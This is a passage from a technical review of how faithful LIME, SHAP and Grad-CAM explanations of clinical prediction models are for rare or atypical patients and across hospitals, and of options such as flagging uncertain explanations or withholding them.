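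| Dhaini and colleagues | Short texts | Genders | Significant differences in 72.4% of combinations |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | Credit, employment, education | Sex, age, race, health and others | 19 faithfulness differences, none in the two most faithful models |

### Rare conditions and rare outcomes

Having a rare disease makes a patient unusual more directly than being male or female does. In *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers*, Alshreef (2026) warns that heat maps and lists of important inputs may be unstable when a model is trained on few cases or highly imbalanced data, and suggests that models people can read directly may then be preferable. This is a reasonable opinion rather than an experimental result, and it fits the argument that a model's output is more likely to be arbitrary when its training data included few similar patients.

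One experiment sounds like a test of this idea. In *Can We Trust Explanation!*, Shah, ten Teije and Volders compared LIME and SHAP on "highly imbalanced" breast-cancer treatment data, made up of 60,000 synthetic patient records from a Dutch cancer organisation. A random forest predicted whether and when each patient would have surgery and four kinds of therapy. Some outcomes were very rare, with only 734 patients (1.2%) having chemotherapy both before and after surgery.

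Shah and colleagues balanced their data before generating explanations. They used SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by filling in points between a rare case and similar rare cases, until every answer was equally common. They then measured fidelity on ten randomly chosen patients. Patients who had chemotherapy both before and after surgery were rare in the original records but not in the rebalanced data. If the ten came from the original records, there was an 88% chance that they included no such patients.

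The study reported fidelity separately for each treatment but not for rare and common answers. Across ten cases, SHAP scored higher than LIME overall, and LIME did especially badly on chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Both methods did well on surgery, although one answer was more than nine times as common as the other in the original data. Surgery was also the only treatment with just two possible answers, which makes it easier to imitate, so this result doesn't show that imbalance improves explanations. The effect of rarity is still unknown.

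The same data could have allowed a better test, because they included 1,623 men, who rarely get breast cancer. Comparing the explanations for several hundred of these men with those for women of similar age and tumour stage would have shown whether, at least for this model, fidelity was lower for a group that really is small.

Scoring heat maps by their overlap with a radiologist's outline penalizes the same error more heavily when the finding is small. If a lung nodule covers 2 cells of a 14-by-14 map, and the map highlights those 2 cells and 4 of their neighbours, the intersection over union is 2/6, or 0.33. If a large area of pneumonia covers 40 cells, and the map highlights all 40 and 4 of their neighbours, the score is 40/44, or 0.91. A comparison using this score would show much worse explanations for small findings, even though both maps highlighted 4 cells too many.

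Overlap also measures agreement with radiologists rather than faithfulness, as the map that highlighted the word "portable" showed. A low overlap score for a rare or complicated finding could mean that the map incorrectly shows what the model used, or that the model used the wrong part of the image.

### How close the prediction is to the threshold

Comparing rare and common outcomes has another pitfall, because patients with rare outcomes also tend to get different predicted probabilities. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, used a hospital's records of sepsis patients, among other data, to test explanations of XGBoost models. The outcome was a return to the emergency room, which happened in 16% of cases. They changed the inputs that the explanations named most often to values outside the ranges linked to the prediction,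 and measured fidelity as

$$\mathcal F=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{x'\in X'}\frac{|Y(x)-Y(x')|}{Y(x)}$$

Here *Y(x)* is the probability the model gives to its predicted outcome, and each *x′* is an altered copy of the record. A larger number suggests that the inputs listed in the explanation mattered to the prediction.

This score depends on the model's original predicted probability. XGBoost adds up its trees on a scale called log-odds, then converts the total to a probability. Suppose two patients' explanations are equally good, in that changing the inputs listed in each lowers the log-odds by 1. For a patient with a predicted probability of 0.55, the probability falls to 0.31, and the score is 0.44. For a patient at 0.95, it falls only to 0.87, and the score is 0.08. The second explanation looks far worse, although its inputs have the same effect on the log-odds.

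This score would make the explanations for sepsis patients with rare complications look poor if most of their predictions were near 0.95, and good if most were near 0.55, for reasons unrelated to rarity. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing unusual patients with ordinary ones who have about the same predicted probability, or by using log-odds to measure the effect of the changes.

### Measuring how unusual each patient is

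Comparisons between groups can miss a very large problem. Suppose explanations match the model for 95% of typical patients and 60% of atypical ones, and that 10% of women and 6% of men are atypical (all invented figures). Fidelity is then 91.5% for women and 92.9% for men. In general,

$$F_{\text{men}}-F_{\text{women}}=(q_{\text{women}}-q_{\text{men}})\,(F_{\text{typical}}-F_{\text{atypical}})$$

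where *q* is the share of each sex that is atypical. In this example it is 0.04 × 35 = 1.4 points, the same as LIME's gap on the intensive care neural network. A gap of that size is compatible with a disaster for atypical patients. It is also compatible with no effect of rarity at all, and if the two sexes had equal shares of atypical patients, the gap would be zero however bad the explanations were. The comparisons of adults and children in Luo's asthma studies have the same weakness.

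A better design gives every patient a score for how unusual their record is. One candidate is the Mahalanobis distance, which Alshreef lists among the ways to check whether two sets of clinical data are alike. It measures how far a record is from the average, taking into account which values normally go together:

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

*μ* holds the average of each input, and *Σ* records how much the inputs vary and how they are correlated. With two inputs, this reduces to

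$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the distances from average in standard deviations and *ρ* is the correlation. Suppose temperature and pulse have a correlation of 0.5. A patient whose temperature is 2 standard deviations above average and whose pulse is 1 above has a *D*² of 4. If the pulse is 1 below average instead, *D*² is 9.3. Under a normal distribution, about 14% of patients would be more unusual than the first and about 1% more unusual than the second. The score therefore picks out the patient with a high fever and a slow pulse, whose separate values are not especially strange.

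It would work less well for a patient with a rare disease and an ordinary chart, or in a hospital whose patients form several distinct clusters. Distance to the nearest training records is an alternative when patients form clusters, but identifying patients with rare diseases would require a list of rare diagnoses.

None of the group comparisons by Balagopalan, Dai, Dhaini or Van den Bulck and their colleagues relates explanation quality to a score like this. Frye and colleagues came closer with artificial outliers, but they had no patient data and no ordinary records for comparison. The data for a first clinical test already exist. In an intensive care test set of about 2,100 records, the most unusual 5% would be about 105 patients. If explanations matched the model for 85% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 78% to 92%. That is narrow enough to distinguish them from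 typical patients if explanations matched the model for 95% of the typical group.

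## What happens to explanations outside the training population?

Clinicians may also use a model on patients from another hospital or decade, or on images from another make of scanner. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes three ways in which new data can differ from the training data. In covariate shift, the patients' records differ from those in the training data, for example when a model trained on elderly people is used on younger ones. In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, as in an outbreak. In concept shift, the same record comes to imply a different outcome or diagnosis, for instance after a change in clinical guidelines.

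Concept shift alone does not change a model's explanations. LIME and SHAP use the patient's record, the model and some reference data, but they do not use the patient's outcome. If a new treatment suddenly halved deaths from sepsis, the intensive care model would overstate many patients' risk, but its explanations would be as faithful as before. Poor predictions at a new hospital are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that the model's explanations are less faithful there.

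### How far predictions can fall

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five kinds of model to recognise chronic kidney disease, using data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. On Vellore patients kept out of training, all five models had an AUROC of 1.00, meaning they ranked every patient with the disease above every patient without it. On 97 patients from Boston, 23.7% of whom had the disease, AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

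Eniolade also tested conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The method used 60 Vellore patients with known diagnoses to set the minimum probability for including an answer, with a target of at least 90% of sets containing the right one. The share of sets that contain the right answer is called coverage, which is unrelated to the share of patients who get an explanation. Coverage was between 80% and 98% in Vellore and between 21% and 25% in Boston. The 90% guarantee holds only if new patients come from the same distribution as the 60.

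These figures are weak evidence of how a kidney model would perform at a typical second hospital. The Boston data are a demonstration sample of 100 patients, released for workshops and software testing, and Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test rather than an external validation. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston data, so every patient there was given a typical Vellore value for each of the seven. With only 23 cases of kidney disease, each AUROC is also uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction.

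The logistic regression appears to have given every Boston patient the same diagnosis, rather than gradually losing accuracy. It always returned a single answer for each patient, and its coverage was 23.7%, exactly the share of Boston patients with the disease. A model that predicted kidney disease for everyone would have the same coverage. The Boston diagnoses came from a formula based mainly on creatinine, which was also an input to the model, so ranking patients by creatinine alone should have worked very well. Something else in the records must have outweighed creatinine in the model's predictions.

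A faithful explanation might have revealed what that was. If one field was recorded in different units in Boston and raised everyone's predicted risk, it would have appeared near the top of almost every list. The study tested no explanations, so this is only a possibility.

Guan and colleagues describe a milder shift, in which seven models of acute kidney injury ranked patients about as well after nine years as at the start, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four X-ray collections and found that performance dropped substantially on the other three. They also trained a network to recognise which collection an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. A diagnostic model could rely on the same features that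 distinguish the collections, as the invented pneumonia model relied on the word "portable".

### Faithfulness scores that rise out of domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, directly tested faithfulness under shift. They trained language models to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, using six collections that covered films, restaurants, groceries, musical instruments and other subjects. They tested each model on its own collection and on two others. The explanations often scored higher for faithfulness on the unfamiliar collections, though the researchers had expected lower scores.

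The scores were versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, rescaled so that higher is better for both. With five attribution methods and 12 unfamiliar pairings, there are 60 comparisons for each score. Their published figures, rounded to two decimal places, give these counts:

| Score | Higher out of domain | Lower | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| Sufficiency | 21 | 33 | 6 |
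| Comprehensiveness minus random baseline | 21 | 31 | 8 |
| Sufficiency minus random baseline | 21 | 30 | 9 |

The random baseline is the score for an "explanation" that picks words at random. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness of the DeepLift method rose from 0.16 on Yelp reviews to 0.21 on film-review sentences and 0.23 on full film reviews. The random baseline rose from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's advantage was 0.04 on all three datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading and recommend always comparing methods with the random baseline. With the baseline subtracted, explanations scored worse out of domain somewhat more often than they scored better, though many of the differences were only 0.01 or 0.02.

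Part of the rise could come from the rescaling. Apart from limits that keep it between 0 and 1, the comprehensiveness score is

$$\frac{f(x)-f(x_{\text{without top }K})}{f(x)-f(\text{empty})}$$

where *f* is the probability of the predicted answer and the empty text has every word blanked out. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a familiar review and 50% sure of an empty one. If deleting the top words lowers its confidence by 9 points, the score is 9/45, or 0.20. On an unfamiliar review it may be only 80% sure, and then the same 9-point fall scores 9/30, or 0.30. The explanation looks better because the model was less confident to begin with. The rescaling pushes sufficiency the other way. If keeping only the top words costs 18 points, sufficiency is 0.60 for the familiar review and 0.40 for the unfamiliar one. This matches the first two rows of the table, although Chrysostomou and Aletras didn't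 test it as a cause.

Inputs unlike the training data may also have distorted the scores. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) both raise this problem for images.

Some of the increase may be real, however. The phrase "sound good" is rare in grocery reviews, so a model trained on them relies mostly on "work great" when given a review of a musical instrument. If only a few words in a text were common in the training data, the prediction may depend on them almost entirely, and a short explanation can then be very faithful.

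Accuracy usually fell on the unfamiliar collections, which makes the scores harder to compare. The exception was a model trained on IMDB film reviews, which did almost equally well on Yelp (an F1 score of 91.0, against 91.1 on IMDB). On Yelp, the advantage over random words shrank for all five methods on both scores. For the best method, it fell from 0.32 to 0.24 on comprehensiveness. This pairing comes closest to holding accuracy constant, and it suggests that explanations get worse, but it is only one of 12.

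*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), a later study that used the same pairings, found that both scores were higher in familiar text than in unfamiliar text, except for Yelp. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the data and on how the researchers trained the model, so we can't safely assume that either result applies to hospital records.

### Heat maps at three sites

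In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two image models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The models were a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The researchers then ran both models unchanged on X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi.

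For each finding that a model flagged, such as an enlarged heart, they measured how far the Grad-CAM map concentrated on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If 80% of the attribution falls within a chest that covers half of the image, *E* is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. The study also used LIME and SHAP on a sample of the X-rays.

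This is a measure of plausibility, like overlap with a radiologist's outline. The study did include a randomisation test, and the maps passed it. For the convolutional network there is also an exact result. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map *M* adds up to the model's score for the finding:

$$\sum_{u,v}M(u,v)=HW\,(z-b)$$

Here *H* and *W* are the map's height and width, *z* is the score and *b* is a constant. The equation holds for any X-ray from any hospital, so a test that checks only this sum cannot detect a decline. SHAP passes surrogate tests for a similar reason.

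Explanations shifted between hospitals. The convolutional network's maps were significantly less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and significantly more concentrated for none. Combining all findings hid this because the hospitals had different mixes of findings. For the transformer, *E* rose for some findings and fell for others.

Chapagai and colleagues then asked whether flags with plausible maps were more likely to be correct. They scored this from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that *E* carried no information. For the convolutional network, *E* scored 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's own confidence scored higher at all three sites (0.65, 0.61 and 0.69).

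The difference between sites caused problems when Chapagai and colleagues combined *E* with the model's confidence to detect errors. At the NIH, flags whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the combined detector learned to treat such maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi those flags were more often right, and adding *E* made the detector worse. The researchers think most of this reversal came from the mix of findings, since *E* was close to uninformative within any one finding. Label quality may also have contributed, because software had extracted the NIH diagnoses from written reports and some flags counted as wrong there were probably right.

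Accuracy also changed across sites in this study. The convolutional network's average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.82 on the findings shared with Stanford and rose from 0.83 to 0.89 on those shared with Hanoi. At the thresholds set on NIH data, the share of cases of fluid in the lungs (edema) it detected fell from 42% to under 1% at Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a study by Mamun and colleagues in which the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable at new sites while calibration got worse. The maps would therefore have given a doctor at a new hospital little reason for reassurance.

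### Attributions for patients with dementia

In *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on ADNI, a research cohort, to distinguish people with normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease, then tested them on a second cohort, OASIS-3. One model used seven items from clinical records, such as age, education and the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory and thinking. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 on ADNI to 0.80 on OASIS-3.

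They explained predictions from this kind of data with SHAP and with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's rates of change along a path from a reference record to the patient's. The MMSE was the most important input in both cohorts, but the order of the other inputs differed between them. The two methods' overall rankings had a correlation of 0.94 in ADNI and 0.96 in OASIS-3. That is strong agreement, although with only seven inputs, swapping two neighbours in a ranking is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.96. Agreement between the methods also doesn't show that either is faithful to the model.

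The MMSE's first place in both cohorts is weak evidence that the model's reasoning carried over, because doctors use the MMSE to diagnose dementia and it would probably come first in almost any cohort. The changes lower in the ranking aren't evidence of failure either. The model applied the same fixed rule to both cohorts, but an input's average importance can easily change when the people do. In ADNI, 35% of the records came from people with normal cognition, compared with 78% in OASIS-3. Brima and colleagues themselves caution that a change in attributions doesn't establish that a model has failed.

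### Using changed explanations as an alarm

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose monitoring a model by checking whether its attributions change. The method needs no outcomes, which matters because a hospital may wait months to learn whether its predictions were right. It computes SHAP values for a set of earlier patients and for the new ones, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets of explanations apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is using its inputs in much the same way as before.

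Comparing SHAP values between old and new data can detect changes that checking each input separately would miss. In one simulation, the outcome was the product of two inputs, which were unrelated in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Separate tests of the inputs found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the SHAP values had clearly changed (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷). The simulation used 50,000 records from each period, far more than most wards would have.

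If the monitor uses marginal SHAP values, it should also ignore changes in inputs that the model doesn't use. Conditional SHAP values could cause false alarms because they can assign importance to those inputs.

Mougan and colleagues show that if the model gives two patients different predictions, their SHAP values must differ too, because the totals differ. SHAP values can also differ when the predictions are the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) restates an example in which a model adds two inputs together. In the old data the first input runs from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both datasets, running from 1 to 3, but the attributions change completely.

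For example, suppose the intensive care model adds points for age and for blood results. One hospital's patients are old with fairly good results, and another's are young with very bad ones. Both hospitals could have the same distribution of predicted risks, but age would dominate the explanations at the first and blood results would dominate at the second. The monitor would raise an alarm even though every explanation was correct.

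The monitor can also miss problems. In the sepsis example, a new treatment made the predictions too high without changing any record, so the SHAP values would be the same as before. With image models, the monitor may miss unfamiliar inputs. According to Chrysostomou and Aletras, Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions for out-of-distribution images looked too much like those for familiar images to tell the two apart. An alarm is a reason to investigate the model, but it doesn't show whether the predictions or explanations are wrong.

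### An experiment that would separate the failures

None of these studies distinguishes a wrong model or an arbitrary output from an explanation that misrepresents the model. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that researchers should judge an attribution method's robustness independently of how well the model was trained, and one way to do this is to use a model that is correct by construction.

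Researchers could train a model on intensive care records from one hospital and freeze it. They would then take real records from a second hospital and replace the outcomes with ones simulated from the model's predictions. A patient with a predicted risk of 38% would die in 38% of the draws. The model's risks would be correct at both hospitals, so bad predictions could not cause a fall in faithfulness at the second. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) used a similar design to evaluate predictions, combining real records from several US hospitals in the eICU database with simulated outcomes so that the true risk was known.

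Checking whether the model is wrong about actual patients at the second hospital would still require the real outcomes. Switching between real and simulated outcomes should not change any faithfulness score, and a score that did change would be measuring something other than faithfulness.

Comparing faithfulness scores between hospitals is harder because the scores can change, as they did with the reviews, even when the faithfulness of the explanations doesn't. The researchers should subtract the score for random deletions at each hospital, try several replacement values and compare patients with similar predicted risks. They should also include a second model with a known formula, such as a scorecard with one interaction added, and check whether the explanations recover the formula equally well at both hospitals. SHAP should use the same background data throughout.

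The researchers could detect arbitrary outputs by training several copies of the model on the first hospital's data from different random starting points. If the copies agree about the first hospital's patients but not the second's, the outputs at the second are partly arbitrary. Comparing two models, one trained at each hospital, would not be a substitute for this test. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) compared how models from two institutions scored the same patients hour by hour. The median correlation was 0.54 for one institution's patients and 0.59 for the other's, compared with about 0.9 between models from the same institution. Explanations of models that disagree this much should differ, however good the explanation method is.

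| Result at the second hospital | What has failed |
|---|---|
| Predictions don't match the real outcomes, but faithfulness holds | The model is wrong |
| Faithfulness falls, even with simulated outcomes that match the predictions | The explanation misreports the model |
| Retrained copies disagree, and each explanation is faithful to its own copy | The output is arbitrary |

The comparison also needs to separate the effect of a patient's hospital from the effect of an unusual record. The researchers could measure each record's distance from the training data and use it to divide the patients at each hospital into ordinary and unusual groups. If faithfulness fell for unusual patients at both hospitals and held for ordinary patients at both, then coming from another hospital would not by itself make explanations less faithful. With about 435 patients in each of the four groups, the experiment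 would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 90% in the share of explanations that pass a test. The eICU database has more than 200,000 admissions, so finding enough patients should not be difficult.

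## What can be done when a patient's explanation is unreliable?

The remedy depends on what has gone wrong. If an explanation describes the model inaccurately, more computation or a better surrogate can correct it. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction is worth showing as it is. If the prediction is arbitrary, as the 45% risk of the man with the gut bleed may be, fixing the explanation won't help, and the doctor needs a warning about the prediction instead.

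### Sampling noise

LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model on a random sample of altered records, so some of the error in their attributions is sampling noise. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces versions of the two methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that measure this noise. They give the same attributions as the originals but add a credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. In one case from data on reoffending, the intervals overlapped so much after 100 altered copies that nobody could tell which input mattered most. After 2,000 copies, the person's sex clearly ranked first. A doctor who saw the first set of intervals would know not to rely on the ranking.

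The same calculation estimates how many more copies an explanation needs. For a 95% interval, the number is

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

Here *S* is the number of copies already run, *s*² is the weighted average squared difference between the surrogate and the model, *π̄* is the average weight of a copy, and *W* is the acceptable margin of error on either side of an attribution.

The patient with a high fever and a slow pulse has a predicted risk of 40%, which would be 10% if either sign were absent. LIME's best linear fit is off by 7.5 percentage points on every copy, so *s*² is 0.075². After 100 equally weighted copies, reaching a margin of one percentage point would take about 760 more, and a margin of half a point about 3,360 more.

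Slack and colleagues show mathematically that more copies remove the noise but not the surrogate's error. With unlimited copies, this patient's attribution for fever would settle at 15 points, although the model's output would fall by 30 points if the fever were gone. The credible interval would shrink to zero width around the wrong number. BayesLIME also estimates how badly the surrogate fits, and a hospital that shows the intervals should show this estimate too. Here it would stay at about 7.5 points. Neither the interval nor the estimate shows whether a retrained model would give a different output.

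Slack and colleagues tested their methods on images and on data about credit and reoffending, not on patients. They also made the calculation up to twice as fast by choosing the copies for which the surrogate's predictions were most uncertain.

Running a large model thousands of times per patient takes a lot of computation. Training a second model to predict the attributions directly reduces this, but some of its predictions are badly off. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) use extra computation only for those cases. One of their two ways to find them is to train the second model 20 times from different random starting points and flag the cases on which the 20 versions disagree most. For each flagged case, they combine the second model's attributions with a new estimate from sampling in a weighted mixture.

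This identified the poor explanations well. On income data, the half of the cases that looked most reliable had a mean squared error below 0.003, compared with 0.014 overall, so the other half must have averaged at least 0.025. The mixture also worked better than replacing the fast attributions with sampled estimates. In two of the four data sets, the sampled estimates were worse than the fast attributions, so replacement increased the error, while the mixture reduced it.

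This method still gives everyone an explanation, but it takes more computing time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured error as the distance from SHAP values computed with a very large number of runs, so their method brings an explanation closer to SHAP but doesn't correct any flaws in SHAP itself. None of their data were medical.

### Changing the surrogate or the comparison

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the fidelity gaps they had found between groups. They fitted LIME's linear surrogate, gave more weight to the records it misclassified, and refitted the surrogate. For neural networks, this reduced the gaps in three of the four data sets and left the reoffending gap unchanged. The improvement was significant for the income data, though only at the 10% level, and gaps of one to two points remained. Average fidelity did not change significantly.

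They had less success with a shallow decision tree as a global surrogate. Before fitting the tree, they repeated records from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. In the intensive care data, this balancing looked promising for the neural network but substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression. A hospital that tries such a repair should therefore measure the gap again.

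Reweighting can't make a linear surrogate represent an interaction. Suppose the software gives the record with fever and a slow pulse so much weight that the surrogate matches the model's 40% exactly. The best fit to the other copies is then

$$g=0+20F+20P$$

in percentage points. The attribution for fever rises from 15 to 20, closer to the true drop of 30, but the surrogate now returns 20% for a patient with only one of the two signs, where the model returns 10%.

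Switching from marginal to conditional Shapley values might also help, but conditional values are hardest to estimate for patients with few others like them.

Better matched background data have the same drawback. Suppose a hospital compares a woman with cystic fibrosis only with its eight other patients who have the disease. If those eight patients' predicted risks have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the background average is uncertain by more than 10 points in either direction. Her attributions add up to the difference between her predicted risk and that average, so their total is just as uncertain.

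### Withholding explanations that fail a test

A hospital can also withhold explanations it can't repair. In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, explanations passed the tests for 95% of the 900 typical patients and 60% of the 100 atypical ones. Suppose the hospital adopts a stricter test, which passes 80% of the typical patients' explanations and 30% of the atypical patients'. Then 720 typical and 30 atypical patients get an explanation, and coverage falls from 91.5% to 75%.

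The explanations that remain after some are withheld may be better on average, but atypical patients make up only 4% of the people who get one, compared with 10% of all patients. Their doctors may want an explanation most, since few doctors have treated many similar people.

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, train a model to predict which explanations are poor. Their system, REX, takes the attributions together with their scores for faithfulness and stability, and returns an estimate *φ* of the explanation's quality. Its rule is

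$$m(x)=\begin{cases}\text{no output}&\text{if }\phi(x)<\tau\\[2pt]\text{prediction and explanation}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *τ* is a threshold that the user sets. REX withholds the prediction as well as the explanation, which is a drastic step for an alert system. The woman with the 38% risk would set off no alert if the software couldn't explain her prediction well enough.

Two of the five data sets in the main experiment were medical. One held synthetic breast-cancer records, and the model predicted whether a patient needed surgery. The other held measurements of brain activity, and the model predicted whether someone was asleep. An explanation counted as good if it was not among the least faithful 10% or the least stable 10%, and if it broadly agreed with clinical guidelines about which inputs should matter. Stradiotti and colleagues compared REX with simpler rules, including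 the record's distance from the training data and the model's confidence in its prediction:

| What the rule uses | AUROC, breast cancer | AUROC, sleep |
|---|---|---|
| REX | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Distance from the training records | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Model's confidence | 0.62 | 0.24 |

The 0.61 for distance is weak evidence that explanations are worse for unusual patients, and in the sleep data the figure was close to chance. A "poor" explanation may also have been faithful to the model and only disagreed with the guidelines.

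The 0.24 figure is a reason not to withhold explanations whenever the model is unsure. In the sleep data, poor explanations tended to come with more confident predictions, so that rule would have done worse than withholding explanations at random.

Much of REX's success came from judging plausibility. On the sleep data, a version that used only plausibility scored 0.76, almost as high as the full system, while versions that used only faithfulness or only stability scored 0.67 and 0.57. But a hospital shouldn't withhold explanations just for being implausible, because it would lose useful ones such as the heat map that highlighted the word "portable".

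Stradiotti and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will score. Distance from the training data had an AUROC of 0.39 in this case, so people tended to find the explanations for more unusual shots more plausible.

### Detecting unfamiliar patients

Another option is to withhold explanations for patients whose records look unfamiliar, without testing the explanations themselves. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 detectors of unfamiliar patients on two collections of intensive care records, eICU (54,826 patients) and MIMIC-IV (18,180). Each detector was trained on one set of patients and then tested on distinguishing similar patients from unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUROC of the best detector for each task.

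| Unfamiliar patients | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from the other database | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Younger patients, after learning from those over 70 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Other ethnic groups, after learning from white patients | 0.61 | – |
| Other wards, after learning from a cardiovascular unit | – | 0.80 |
| Records with one value multiplied by 10 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Records with one value multiplied by 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

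The near-perfect results in the first row are less useful than they look, because using these detectors to decide when to withhold explanations would mean withholding them from nearly all patients at a second hospital, including those who closely resemble patients at the first. The inputs included how many times staff took each measurement, so the detectors may have picked up differences in hospital routines more than differences between patients.

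The detectors' poor results for age may not be a failure either, because a 69-year-old and a 71-year-old can have very similar records. But the detectors also missed many records in which one value had been multiplied by 10, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that such records clearly differ from the originals.

Detectors that rely on the model's confidence can do worse than chance. For a simple neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, the highest predicted probability had an AUROC of 0.13 for spotting eICU patients, because the network was usually more confident about them than about familiar patients. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with models that predict cancer survival from CT scans. Four of the standard detectors it tested had average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.49 for spotting scans taken with unfamiliar scanner settings.

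Even a fairly good detector would substantially reduce the invented hospital's coverage. Suppose it flags 60 of the 100 atypical patients and 100 of the 900 typical ones, and flagged explanations pass the original tests as often as others in the same group. Of the 160 flagged explanations, 29 would fail the tests anyway. The hospital would needlessly withhold the other 131, which would pass.

| Rule for showing an explanation | Typical patients explained | Atypical patients explained | Coverage | Atypical share of those explained |
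|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the original tests | 855 | 60 | 91.5% | 6.6% |
| Passes the stricter test | 720 | 30 | 75.0% | 4.0% |
| Passes the original tests and is not flagged | 760 | 24 | 78.4% | 3.1% |

The detector would be more useful for deciding which explanations to check. About 18% of the flagged explanations fail the tests, compared with 8.5% of all explanations. If the hospital can run only 160 thorough checks that use many more altered copies and several retrained models, it makes sense to start with the flagged patients.

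### What the clinician should see instead

If a system leaves the explanation blank, a doctor might take this as a sign that the prediction is wrong, when the software had only failed to find a stable list of inputs. The system should at least show why the explanation is missing.

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) discusses how to explain a system's refusal to answer. If the system refuses because a patient is an outlier, it can always report that the record is unlike the training data, but this is not very informative. An autoencoder, one of the detectors in the intensive care benchmark, can provide a more specific reason. It is a neural network that learns to compress records and rebuild them, and it rebuilds unfamiliar records badly. For the patient with a temperature of 39.8°C and a pulse of 62, it might rebuild the pulse as 105, and the system could then report that the pulse is unusually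 low for someone with that temperature. The doctor could check this at the bedside, although it explains why the record is unusual, not how the model reached its prediction.

A different explanation suits a patient whose score is too close to the threshold for a clear answer. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) presents a method for linear models that give no prediction when the score falls in a middle range. The method finds the smallest set of inputs whose values keep the score in that range, whatever the other inputs are.

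Suppose a model gives 30 points for a ventilator, 20 for kidney failure, 6 for low platelets and 4 for fever, and makes no prediction when the total is between 28 and 42. A patient on a ventilator has healthy kidneys, low platelets and no fever, for a total of 36. The ventilator and the healthy kidneys are enough to explain why the model makes no prediction, because the other two inputs can only move the total between 30 and 40. The ventilator alone is not enough, since kidney failure would take the total to at least 50. Such an explanation is exactly faithful to the model, but so far the method works only for linear models.

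The system could also show similar past patients and what happened to them. The search needs a distance limit, because a search for the 10 nearest patients always finds 10, however different they are. One possible limit is the 95th percentile of the distances between training patients and their nearest neighbours. If no past patient is within the limit, the system should show none and display a message explaining why. The hospital also has to choose which inputs define similarity. For the man with the gut bleed, a search based on urea would mostly return people with failing kidneys. Even well-chosen past patients only provide evidence about his likely outcome, and don't explain why the model predicted 45%.

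It would also help to know how well the model performs for patients unlike those it was developed on. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts death after aortic valve replacement through a catheter. They used an autoencoder to score how closely patients in a Dutch heart registry resembled those in the model's development data, then measured its performance separately for similar and dissimilar patients. In some settings the model performed poorly overall but as well as it had originally for some groups, while in others it performed acceptably overall but badly for some groups. A hospital can apply a trained autoencoder without access to the original patients' records, so a developer could supply one with the model.

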